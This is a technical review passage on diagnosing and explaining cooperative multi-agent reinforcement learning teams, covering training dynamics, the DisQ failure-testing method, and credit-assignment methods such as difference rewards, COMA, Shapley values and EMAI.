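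Khlifi and colleagues trained five algorithms on seven foraging tasks and three warehouse tasks, with ten seeds each. In foraging, MAA2C almost always beat MAPPO. To find out why, they examined one seed of a task with three agents and five food items. MAA2C's policies changed slowly at first, then a lot, and became less random. MAPPO's policies seemed to be stuck for more than a million steps, and one movement action dominated its task-switching plot. They suggest that MAPPO's clipping, which limits how far each update can move the policy, trapped it in a poor policy early on.

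It is reasonable to guess that clipping held MAPPO back, but a single seed can't establish this. Retraining MAPPO with several clipping limits would test it directly. Papadopoulos and colleagues later found that MAA2C also did best in difficult foraging tasks with sparse rewards, but that MAPPO did much better than MAA2C in RWARE, so clipping doesn't hurt performance in every task.

The Q-learning methods (IQL, VDN and QMIX) learned almost nothing in RWARE. Papoudakis and colleagues attributed this largely to the sparse rewards. Khlifi and colleagues noticed that the successful MAPPO and MAA2C teams relied heavily on action 0, which the Q-learners had not learned to exploit. Q-learners train on stored experience, which may contain too few examples of that action in the situations where it helps. But the Q-learners' failure at the task could also explain why they didn't exploit the action,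 since a team that has never learned to deliver shelves may have no use for it. Neither explanation seems complete, because Papadopoulos and colleagues found that QPLEX, another value decomposition method, did notably better than QMIX in RWARE without any advanced exploration technique.

Khlifi and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required increases with the number of agents and that task switching may work poorly when actions are continuous. A more basic limit is that each measurement describes only one agent. Two robots that keep blocking each other can have the same entropies as two that take turns, though the conflict counts that Cardei and colleagues used would distinguish the two pairs. Statistical tests can look for influence between agents, but they can give false positives. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos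 and Psannis, 2026) reports that one such test, run on training data, found influence between agents that had never met.

### How different the agents are

One way to describe the whole team is to compare its members in pairs. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, define three distances between two agents:

- The action-based distance compares how often they take each action over a period of time.
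- The trajectory-based distance depends on how much the areas they observe overlap.
- The contribution-based distance is the difference between their Q-values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The team's *role diversity* is the average distance over all pairs of agents. Hu and colleagues use it to choose a training method and recommend separate networks when action-based diversity is high. Their results partly support this. In Simple Spread, where diversity was 14.1, agents with a shared network gained 198 points over a common starting level, compared with 143 for agents with separate networks. But two tasks with almost the same diversity gave different results. In Tag (17.8), sharing a network made little difference, with gains of 59 and 57, while in a two-agent version of DoubleSpread (17.6), it reduced the gain from 53 to 16.

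The contribution-based distance is harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues took the Q-values from VDN teams. In these teams, only the sum of the agents' values estimates a return, so the distance between two agents can change while their behaviour stays the same. They found that QMIX performed much worse than VDN on the three StarCraft tasks where this diversity exceeded 0.5, but all three tasks used the same mix of units, against three, four or five enemies.

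*System Neural Diversity* (2023) compares agents by how differently they would act, and acknowledges that reducing a team to one number loses a lot of information. Comparing every pair also becomes slow in large teams, because 500 agents form 124,750 pairs. Ray (2026), in *Graph-SND*, cut the time to measure a team of that size from 15.5 seconds to 1.6 by sampling about a tenth of the pairs. In a training run with 100 agents, the sampled value stayed close to the value computed from all pairs. Sampling solves the speed problem, but an average over pairs can still hide a single faulty robot, as a mean-field headcount can.

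### Training as a dynamical system

Abdallah's agents looked settled when they were not. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem with tools from the mathematics of systems that change over time. The state of their system is the set of parameters that the agents have learned, such as network weights, and each step is a learning update. In simplified form, agent $i$'s parameters change according to

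$$\theta^i_{h+1} = g^i(\theta^i_h, s_h, \mathbf{a}_h) + \nu_h$$

where $g^i$ is the learning rule, $s_h$ and $\mathbf{a}_h$ are the states and actions that the agent learns from, and $\nu_h$ is random noise from exploration, the environment and the sampling of training data. The agents' parameters move together because each agent's experience depends on what the others do.

The parameters may settle at a fixed point, go round in a cycle or wander chaotically. Noise can also keep a system circling when it would otherwise have settled, which produces a *quasi-cycle*. Rudd-Jones and colleagues use three numbers to distinguish these cases:

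- The spread measures how much the parameters still vary late in training.
- The Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which two nearly identical starting points move apart. A negative value suggests a fixed point, a value near zero a cycle, and a positive value chaos.
- The correlation dimension is about 0 for a point and 1 for a loop. A fractional value above 1 suggests chaos.

Researchers trained deep Q-learners on four two-player games and on Simple Spread with three agents. They also drew recurrence plots, which mark every pair of times at which the learners' parameters were nearly the same.

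| Task | Spread | Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.102 | about 0 | 0.438 |
| Matching Pennies | 2.351 | 0.039 | 1.154 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.553 | about 0 | 0.628 |
| Chicken | 0.118 | about 0 | 0.760 |
| Simple Spread | 0.956 | about 0 | 0.441 |

Rudd-Jones and colleagues conclude that the Prisoner's Dilemma reaches a fixed point, that Matching Pennies cycles and that Simple Spread forms a quasi-cycle. Their measurements fit these labels only loosely. By the stated criteria, the values for Matching Pennies indicate chaos. Simple Spread has the same exponent as the Prisoner's Dilemma and almost the same correlation dimension. Its spread is larger, but spread grows with the number and scale of the parameters, so it is hard to compare between games and networks. The label for Simple Spread therefore depends heavily on the recurrence plot, which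 shows a broad band with blurred edges.

In experiments with Matching Pennies, the agents settled when exploration faded to zero, but a small amount of lasting exploration kept them cycling. A discount factor close to 1 suppressed the cycles. Oscillation in a training run can therefore come from the training settings as well as from the task.

Stability also does not imply good performance. Learners stuck at a payoff of 7 in the climbing game would look perfectly stable, although 11 is available. Parameters can also keep changing while the robots act as before, because different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Rudd-Jones and colleagues caution that their estimates come from limited data, that very large systems would take a lot of computation to analyse, and that the method does not yet predict which algorithm will lead to which pattern.

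### Testing where value estimates disagree

Developers also need to find the situations in which a trained team fails. They can run the team from many starting positions, but failures may be rare and simulations slow. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) proposes DisQ, short for "disagreeing Q-values", a method for choosing starting positions that are likely to lead to failure before running the team from them.

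For each agent, DisQ takes the Q-value of its best action in the starting state $s$, written $Q_i^{\max}$. It then adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| Q_i^{\max}(o_i) - Q_j^{\max}(o_j) \right|$$

$D(s)$ is the difference between the returns that two agents expect from state $s$. If one expects 100 and the other expects 20, $D(s)$ is 80. A *Q-value gap* occurs when $D(s)$ exceeds a threshold λ. The argument is that agents trained on the same reward should expect about the same return, so a large difference suggests they will fail to coordinate.

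Gross and colleagues set the threshold λ by running 25 episodes and choosing a value that 90% of the starting states fall below. DisQ then runs only the starts above λ. Checking a start takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation. Because 25 episodes give a rough estimate, the share of starts selected usually ranged from 4% to 25%, compared with the target of 10%.

They tested DisQ in four environments:

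- *Simple Spread*, with two to six agents that have to cover landmarks.
- *Speaker Listener*, in which one agent knows the goal but cannot move, and the other must reach it with the help of the first agent's messages.
- *Coin Collector*, in which two agents gather coins on a grid before time runs out.
- *Knight Wizard Zombies*, in which a knight fights zombies and a wizard heals.

Each team was trained in two ways. Centralised training here means that all agents share one Q-network, while decentralised training is independent Q-learning with a separate network for each agent.

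DisQ needs a source of candidate starts. Gross and colleagues used random sampling and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the starting positions that gave the lowest returns. Each method had a budget of 1,000 episodes, and they repeated every test 25 times. An episode counted as a failure if its return was among the lowest 5% under random testing of the same team, so random testing has a failure rate of about 0.050 by definition. DisQ produced some of its best results in Speaker Listener:

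| Source of starts | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Random with DisQ | 0.109 | 0.114 |
| Genetic | 0.080 | 0.108 |
| Genetic with DisQ | 0.182 | 0.227 |

Gross and colleagues single out the centralised result, a failure rate of 0.182 against 0.050, as their strongest in that setting. Part of the increase comes from the genetic search, but DisQ roughly doubled the failure rate for both sources of starting states. It did not find more failures in total. In the centralised case, the genetic search found 619 failures in 3,395 episodes with DisQ and 2,012 in 25,000 without it. DisQ is therefore most useful when episodes take a lot of computation to run and new candidates take little to generate.

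In two-agent Simple Spread, larger gaps also went with lower returns. On random starts, the average return fell almost every time Gross and colleagues raised the gap threshold.

### Whether the agents should agree at all

An agent's estimate can depend only on what the agent observes. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves what this implies for critics: after enough training, an agent's own critic gives the average of the full-information value over everything that the agent cannot see. (That 2021 paper covers critics of a fixed policy, but much the same averaging applies to a Q-learner whose teammates have stopped changing.)

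Suppose a corridor is open in one start out of five, and the team earns 100 when it is open and nothing when it is blocked. Robot 1 can see the corridor and robot 2 cannot. When the corridor is open, robot 1 can therefore estimate 100 and robot 2 can estimate 20, the average over all starts, and both can be correct given what they see.

| Corridor | Robot 1 expects | Robot 2 expects | Gap | Actual return |
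|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open (1 in 5) | 100 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Blocked (4 in 5) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

With any threshold between 20 and 80, DisQ would select the starts in which the team does well and skip every failure. If the corridor were blocked in only one start out of five, robot 2 would expect 80, and the large gap would occur in the failures instead. In both cases, the large gap occurs in unusual starts that only one robot can recognise, and neither robot has made a mistake. Correct estimates must have the same average over all starts, which is 20 for both robots in the table. If one robot expected 100 in every start and the other 20, at least one would be wrong.

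This matters for Speaker Listener because, in the standard version of the task, the speaker observes the goal but not the listener's position, so its first estimate cannot reflect how far the listener has to travel. A large gap may only mean that the start was difficult. Gross and colleagues did not compare DisQ with a simpler rule, such as running the starts where the agents' estimates are lowest. That comparison would help to separate the two explanations.

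In the paper's own check, the listener ended up nearest to a wrong landmark in about 99% of the failures, but also in about 64% of the other episodes. Across all episodes, the figure was roughly 66% with either kind of training. The standard task has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored the speaker would end up nearest to a wrong one about as often. The high failure rates may therefore come from teams that never learned to communicate, rather than from occasional lapses in teams that did.

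The case for DisQ is stronger in Simple Spread, where the agents can see the landmarks and each other. They have nearly the same information at the start, so a gap between their estimates suggests that at least one is wrong. But agreement does not show that the estimates are right. In one selected start, the two agents' estimates differed by 4.5, just above the threshold of 3.79, and both were around −40, while the team's actual return was −83. Most of the error was common to both agents, so the gap captured only a small part of it.

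### Where DisQ did not help

DisQ assumes that each agent has its own estimates of action values, which rules out MAPPO and most other policy gradient methods. It also assumes that the tester can read those estimates and that the starting state affects how the episode turns out.

Knight Wizard Zombies does not meet the last condition. The agents' starting positions explained only 0.4% of the variation in return, compared with 7% in two-agent Simple Spread, and DisQ did not significantly change the failure rate. Most failures showed no gap at any step (85% with centralised training and 63% with decentralised), so checking later in the episode would not have found them either.

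DisQ sometimes made testing worse at finding failures. For three agents in centralised Simple Spread, it lowered the failure rate from 0.050 to 0.034 with random starts and from 0.207 to 0.059 with the genetic search. It was also unreliable on partly trained teams, whose Q-values were still poor estimates of the return.

The signal may weaken in larger teams. In decentralised Simple Spread with random starts, DisQ's failure rate was 0.085 with two agents, 0.084 with three, 0.076 with four, 0.066 with five and 0.069 with six. But Gross and colleagues trained all the decentralised teams for the same number of steps, so the drop may be due to less accurate Q-values in the larger teams.

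Checking for gaps throughout an episode would catch more failures but raise many false alarms. In decentralised Simple Spread with two agents, 22% of failures had a gap at the start and another 59% developed one later. But 38% of successful episodes also had a gap at some point. Since failures are rare, only about one alarm in eight would be followed by a failure. With centralised training, gaps during the episode were about as common in successes as in failures.

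Gross and colleagues point out that a low return also does not show that coordination was the problem. In the same decentralised task, agents collided in 48% of failures and 22% of other episodes, so about half of the failures involved no collision.

Other tests look for a different kind of failure. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for episodes in which a trained team divides its rewards unevenly. If agent $i$ earns $x_i$ over the episode, their measure, Jain's fairness index, is

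$$\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i x_i^2}$$

The fairness index measures how evenly rewards are divided among agents. If four warehouse robots earn a point per delivery, the index is 1 when each delivers five shelves, and 0.5 when two deliver ten each and the other two stand idle. Across three environments and two learning algorithms, Wang and Xie's search found on average more than three times as many unfair episodes as the best competing method. But the index requires a separate reward for each agent. If all four robots receive the same team reward, it is 1 however they divide the work.

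## Methods that divide credit among agents

When agents share a team reward, estimating one agent's contribution requires comparing the actual episode with a hypothetical one, such as the same episode without that agent. Researchers use these comparisons during training to give each agent a clearer learning signal than the team reward, and after training to explain how much each agent contributed. They often use the same formula for both, but a signal that helps agents learn may still be an inaccurate measure of their contributions.

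### Changing one agent's action

The *difference reward* compares the team's reward with the reward it would have earned if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$, such as standing still:

$$D_i = r(s,\mathbf{a}) - r(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},c_i))$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ is the teammates' actions, which are held fixed. If robot 2 delivers a shelf while robot 4 is turning in a corner, robot 2 gets 1 and robot 4 gets 0. The second term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action, so any action that raises $D_i$ raises the team's reward by the same amount. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this the "Wonderful Life" reward and explains that the subtraction removes some of the noise from the other agents. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* also describes a version that compares an agent's action with its average action instead of a fixed default.

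Computing a difference reward usually takes a simulator that can replay the step, and someone has to choose the default action. COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoids both requirements by using a central critic:

$$A_i = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid h_i)\, Q(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a'_i))$$

COMA's counterfactual baseline averages the Q-values of the actions agent $i$ might have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each one. Suppose a robot moves forward half the time and turns the other half, and the Q-values are 10 for moving forward and 6 for turning. The baseline is 8, so moving forward has an advantage of 2. The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each of agent $i$'s own actions. For four robots with four actions each, it needs four outputs instead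 of one for each of the 256 joint actions.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on StarCraft battles with three to five units per team, training each method 35 times. With five marines, COMA won 81% of battles, compared with 71% for a version that used an ordinary baseline. With two dragoons and three zealots, COMA won 47% and the ordinary-baseline version won 39%, but a simple hand-written rule won 63%.

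COMA's advantage only shows whether an action was better than the agent's usual behaviour, so it is a poor measure of how much the agent contributes. A robot that has learned to always choose the right action has an advantage of zero, because the baseline already assumes that action.

### Averaging over every possible team

Difference rewards are misleading when agents can replace one another. Suppose three agents earn one point if agent 1 and at least one other take part. The team loses its point if agent 1 is removed, but loses nothing if only agent 2 or only agent 3 is removed, so the credits are 1, 0 and 0. If an operator removed both agents with zero credit, the team would earn nothing. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) explains more generally that when the value of a result is a sum over its parts, an agent's marginal contribution includes only the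 parts that it alone secures.

The *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, also considers smaller teams. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ agents and $v(S)$ the return of the group, or *coalition*, $S$. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

An agent's Shapley value is the average change in return when it joins the team, if agents join one at a time in random order. Three agents can join in six orders. Agent 1 completes the team in the four orders where it doesn't come first. Agent 2 completes it only in the order 1, 2, 3, and agent 3 only in the order 1, 3, 2. Their Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

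If an empty team earns nothing, the values always add up to the full team's return. Agents that contribute equally to every coalition get equal credit, and an agent that never changes the result gets none. When the return is the sum of two rewards, each agent's credit is also the sum of its credits for the two. No other rule has all these properties, but they don't make the Shapley value the right answer to every question about a team:

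| The team earns 1 point if | Credit from removing one agent | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| agent 1 and at least one other take part | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| all three take part | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| at least one takes part | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The last two teams have the same Shapley values, although losing one agent ruins the first team and does not harm the second. Removing an agent is a better way to test whether the team can spare it. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a result fairly.

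The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. A team of $n$ agents has $2^n$ coalitions, which is 16 for four agents and 1,048,576 for 20, and if the environment is random, each coalition has to play many episodes. The usual shortcut is to draw random joining orders and average agent $i$'s contribution over them. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. How the coalitions are drawn matters, because picking each one with equal probability would give credits of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 in the first example, which add up to more than the team earned.

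Other shortcuts change what the method learns or computes. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, learn an approximation of Shapley values that can keep up with agents whose behaviour is still changing. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the unstable training of earlier Shapley-based methods to the many coalition values they have to learn, and instead trains the credits to satisfy the properties above. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which trains teams of language models, calls its credits an approximation of the Shapley value but computes them by masking one agent at a time in a recorded run. In the three-agent example, this would again give credits of 1, 0 and 0.

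### Shapley values of trained teams

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, tested sampled Shapley values on trained teams. In their first task, three predators chased a faster prey. They trained five teams and estimated each predator's value from 1,000 pairs of episodes, one with the predator and one without. The estimates differed from the exact values by 5% on average, and predators that caught the prey more often had higher values. When the predators had speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, the faster ones had higher values. The sampling error was 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slowest, mainly because the slowest predator's exact value was close to zero. Three predators form only eight coalitions, however, so this test doesn't show how well sampling works in teams too large for exact values to be practical.

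In Heuillet and colleagues' second task, Harvest, six agents picked apples from trees that stop producing if agents pick all their apples. Five agents had similar Shapley values, and the sixth, which wandered about without picking anything, had a value near zero. When Heuillet and colleagues deleted it, the team's reward stayed at about 450. The Shapley analysis therefore identified an agent that the team didn't need, but deleting each agent in turn would have found it in far fewer episodes. An analysis with five agents and 1,000 samples per agent took about ten hours on a six-core desktop processor.

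Heuillet and colleagues point out that these values are averages over many episodes and can't explain a single episode or action. An operator could learn from them that robot 3 contributes little in general, but not why the team jammed yesterday.

### A cheaper measure of importance

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, averaged difference rewards over all $T$ steps of a test:

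$$\text{importance}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r^t - r^t_{-i}\big)$$

Here $r^t_{-i}$ is the team's reward at step $t$ if agent $i$ does nothing. The program copies the simulator once per agent at each step, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. In foraging with 20 agents, computing exact Shapley values took about two hours for a single step.

In four-agent tasks from Level-Based Foraging and RWARE, importance correlated strongly with the Shapley values and with individual rewards that the agents never received. In a version of foraging with three agents fixed at levels 1, 2 and 3, importance ranked them correctly.

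The agreement is less impressive in the warehouse, because the measure counts only reward that arrives at the same step as the action. A robot gets credit when it delivers a shelf, but none for the 50 steps it took to get there. Another robot that kept the corridor clear gets no credit. Both importance and an individual reward therefore just count each robot's deliveries. Foraging is a better test, because agents often have to load an item together. If two level-1 agents load a level-2 item, each gets credit for the whole reward. If a third level-1 agent joins in, all three get zero.

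Mahjoub and colleagues also used the measure to study why MAA2C beat MAPPO on the same foraging task where Khlifi and colleagues had suspected that MAPPO's clipping was the cause. By the end of training, MAA2C's agents had more similar importance scores than MAPPO's, which Mahjoub and colleagues interpret as better cooperation. Both explanations are based on a single seed, and equal contributions could be a result of good training instead of its cause. Agents without shared parameters also contributed less equally than agents with them, again in one seed, and with IQL and VDN a few of these agents made most of the contribution.

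A good strategy can make some agents more important than others. In a StarCraft-like battle with mixed units, even the marines fell into separate groups by importance. The best strategy there requires some marines to die early, after which they can't contribute.

### Learning whose actions can be random

Removing one agent at a time misses the case where a team can spare either of two agents but not both. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, address this with EMAI, which trains a second team to study the first. Each agent in the original team gets a *masking agent*, which decides at every step whether to replace its action with a random one. The masking agents earn a bonus for each action they randomise, and training penalises them for changing the return:

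$$\min\;\big|J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{masked}})\big|$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the original team's expected return, which Chen and colleagues estimated from 500 episodes. An agent is important at a given step if its masking agent is unlikely to randomise its action. The masking agents learn jointly through a mixing network like QMIX's, so they can account for how their choices combine. They need only the original agents' observations and actions, not their networks.

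In the three-agent example, the masking agents can randomise agent 2 or agent 3 but not both. Which one they randomise may depend on chance during training. EMAI might then rate one of two interchangeable agents as important and the other as unimportant.

To test EMAI, Chen and colleagues randomised the action of whichever agent it rated most important at each step. They divided the resulting change in return by the change from randomising the action of an agent picked at random. A ratio of 1 therefore means that EMAI was no better than picking an agent at random. The table compares EMAI with the best of three other methods in each task, and with the one of those three that uses the agents' learned Q-values as importance scores.

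| Task | EMAI | Best other method | Learned Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 9 mixed units | 4.34 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| StarCraft, 27 marines | 1.60 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| StarCraft, 8 marines | 1.86 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Football, counter-attack | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Football, three against one | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Particles, Spread | 2.83 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| Particles, Reference | 3.63 | 2.86 | 2.25 |

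EMAI did best everywhere, but the test favours it, because it is also trained on how much randomised actions change the return. In a second, more independent experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for moments when the agent that EMAI rated most important was in a situation similar to one from an earlier high-scoring episode, and replaced its action with the recorded one. This raised the return in all seven tasks, and by more than when the other methods chose the agent. In the football counter-attack, the gain was 1.44 with EMAI and 0.07 with the next best method.

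Thirty-six people also watched replays with the important agents marked. Of these, 75% found EMAI's choices closest to their intuition, and 58% found them helpful for spotting flaws in the strategy. Agreement with intuition is weak evidence of accuracy, since football viewers, for example, tend to watch the player with the ball whether or not that player matters most.

### Credit for groups

A single score per agent can't show that two agents are valuable only together. One could give every group its own term in the team's Q-value, but the number of groups also doubles with each added agent. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, avoid listing the groups. Their method, QCoFr, replaces QMIX's mixing network with a weighted sum of continued fractions. A fraction with two levels has the form

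$$\frac{1}{x + \dfrac{1}{y}} = \frac{y}{1+xy}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are weighted sums of the agents' individual Q-values. The product $xy$ multiplies different agents' values together, and more levels produce products of more values. Expanding the fraction gives a coefficient for each agent and each group. The number of levels limits the size of the groups, and the cost of the fractions grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

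On two StarCraft maps, two levels did much better than one. On a harder map with six agents, performance peaked at six levels and fell with more. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to the network fitting accidental patterns. These results suggest that interactions between agents matter for learning these tasks.

It is less clear whether the coefficients describe the interactions correctly. In one battle with five marines, the pairs 3–4 and 3–5 had coefficients of 3.884 and 3.339 while agents 3, 4 and 5 were all firing at one enemy. Agent 1, which had retreated with low health, had a coefficient of 0.552. These numbers match what a viewer would see, but they come from a few selected frames.

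The coefficients also depend on the scale of each agent's Q-values. If every agent's Q-values doubled and the weights in the fractions halved, the team's Q-value and all the agents' choices would stay the same. But the coefficients of single agents would halve, and those of pairs would fall to a quarter. Comparing a pair's coefficient with a single agent's, as in this battle, is therefore risky.

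### What replaces a missing agent

Most simulators cannot delete an agent in the middle of an episode, so Heuillet and colleagues tried three substitutes for removing one: having it do nothing, act at random or copy another agent's action. In Harvest, an agent's Shapley value differed by 73.1 reward units on average between doing nothing and copying. This is a large difference, since an equal split of the team's 450 units among the five useful agents would give each of them 90. Heuillet and colleagues prefer doing nothing, because agents that move at random can destroy trees or run into the edge of the map.

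In a warehouse, however, a robot that does nothing may block an aisle. Its teammates then deliver less, and the calculation credits the robot with deliveries they would have made without it. Mahjoub and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure has this problem. *MACIE* (2025) has the absent agents follow a baseline policy, which may be more realistic, but someone still has to choose that policy.

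The measured contribution of robot 3, which carried a quarter of the load, depends just as much on how its teammates react to its absence. A difference reward keeps the other robots' actions fixed, so it counts every shelf that robot 3 delivers. If the others can react during the episode, robot 3's contribution looks smaller. If they train again without it, they may divide the floor differently and lose almost nothing. All three results can be correct, but only the last shows how much a company would lose in the long run by not buying the robot.

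Teammates that react to an idle robot may also do badly just because they never encountered one in training. Shapley values are especially sensitive to this, because they give every coalition size the same total weight. In a team of 20, half of the weight falls on coalitions in which at most nine of an agent's 19 teammates are active. Training may never have included such situations.

### Credits learned in training

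Value decomposition methods already produce a number for each agent, and there is some theoretical support for using these numbers to judge who contributed. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) proves that fitting the team's value with a sum, as VDN does, implicitly compares each agent's action with a counterfactual baseline. Differences between the values of one agent's actions can therefore be meaningful, but comparisons between agents are not, because shifting a constant from one agent's values to another's leaves the sum unchanged.

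In *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) defined an agent's credit in QMIX as how strongly the team's value responds to that agent's value, $\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_i$. They then trained a version of QMIX in which the agents' values entered the mixing network in a new random order at every training epoch, so the network couldn't learn which value belonged to which agent. On two StarCraft maps, this version performed about as well as ordinary QMIX and distributed credit similarly, so QMIX apparently didn't depend on telling the agents apart. This might be different in a team whose members have very different jobs.

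Liu and colleagues then trained the credits to differ between agents, and performance improved. This training makes the credits easier to tell apart, but it doesn't make them accurate. Learned Q-values weren't always accurate either. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, they identified important agents fairly well in some tasks but did slightly worse than guessing in the battle with 27 marines.

Redundant agents can also make the credits less useful for training. Singh and Rosman (2023), in *The challenge of redundancy on multi-agent value factorisation*, used a StarCraft battle in which 4 exploding units do the important work and 20 others mainly need to stay out of the way. VDN's win rate rose as they cut the extra units from 20 to 15 and then 10. Their method trains a critic for the whole team and traces its output back through the network to each agent's inputs. This method won more often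 than the others on every map. But with no extra units, every method did worse than with ten, so the units they called redundant were probably useful, perhaps by helping the team explore.

### Tracing the effects of one action

After an accident, people usually want to know which action in that episode caused it. Removing actions one by one can also fail to identify the cause. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Removing Suzy's throw therefore doesn't reveal it as the cause, because the bottle would still have broken.

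Theories of *actual causality* try to define "cause" so that it covers such cases. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) applied several definitions to simulated teams and found that the choice of definition affected how much responsibility each agent received. Anyone who reports an agent's responsibility therefore has to say which definition they used.

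An action can also affect the result by changing what teammates do later. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines the part of an action's effect that passes through a chosen group of agents. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues use this idea to divide an action's total effect in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024). In their simulation, an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. In one case the treatment failed, and they estimate that it would have succeeded with 82% probability if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. They attribute 54.4% of this effect to changes in the patient's condition and 45.6% to the later decisions of the clinician and the AI.

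They divide the second part with Shapley values and attribute 26.5% of the whole effect to the AI's responses. They suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted those responses would deserve 73.5% of the blame instead of all of it.

The Shapley step is needed because the agents' separate effects don't sum to their combined effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues examined 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments. The sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from the combined effect by as much as 95%.

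The method may give no credit to an agent that works entirely through others. In a delivery task, a language model told two robots what to do. When the researchers forced one robot to pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions, but its share of the effect was zero because instructions don't move anything themselves. A dispatcher that prevented a traffic jam by redirecting robots would also get zero, and the robots would get the credit.

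Recorded behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what would have happened otherwise, because different causal models can fit the same recordings but predict different alternatives. To get a single answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume a particular relationship between chance events and outcomes, and they acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. They also assume that every agent sees the full state, but robots with a 3 × 3 view see only part of it. Their experiments involved at most three agents and a few dozen steps, and the computation required grows with both.

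## Methods that look inside the agents' policies

A credit score for robot 2 does not show whether it stops at an aisle to give way to robot 3 or for some other reason. To find out, researchers can look at how its policy turns observations into actions. Some design policies to be readable from the start, while others train ordinary networks and examine them afterwards.

### Policies that pass through named concepts

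A *concept bottleneck policy* chooses an action in two steps. The first part of the network estimates quantities that people have names for, such as a teammate's position. The second part receives only those estimates and picks the action:

$$\hat c_i = f_i(o_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid \hat c_i)$$

*Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) adapted this design for teams of agents. The thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes the experiments at length. Training adds a penalty for wrong estimates of the concepts to the usual loss, and the simulator supplies the correct values. In a simulated kitchen with two cooks, the concepts included each cook's position and orientation, what it was carrying and how many tomatoes were in the pot.

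The design allows a simple test for coordination, which is to replace one cook's estimates about its teammate with fixed values and see whether the team's reward falls. Grupen and colleagues trained ten policies in a kitchen with a full set of ingredients and tools on each side, so the cooks could work together or separately. In one team, one cook brought tomatoes to the pot while the other handled dishes and deliveries, and the reward collapsed when the estimates were replaced. In another, each cook made soup on its own side, and the reward did not fall.

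They then replaced the teammate concepts one at a time in the teams that did coordinate. Performance dropped only when they replaced the direction the teammate was facing. Orientations sampled from real episodes had the same effect as a fixed value, so an unfamiliar input did not cause the drop. When they retrained the cooks without the orientation concept, the new teams relied mainly on whether the teammate was carrying soup. Such narrow conventions may help explain why agents trained together do badly with unfamiliar partners.

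A similar test finds agents that contribute nothing. The researchers replaced a cook's estimates about itself, and the reward stayed the same when the cook was one that never moved.

Interventions like these are more convincing evidence of coordination than a statistical link between agents' actions. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a measure of how strongly pursuers influence one another rose slightly at low speeds even for pursuers that followed a fixed rule and ignored their teammates. This "phantom coordination", as the thesis calls it, probably arises because the pursuers all react to the same prey.

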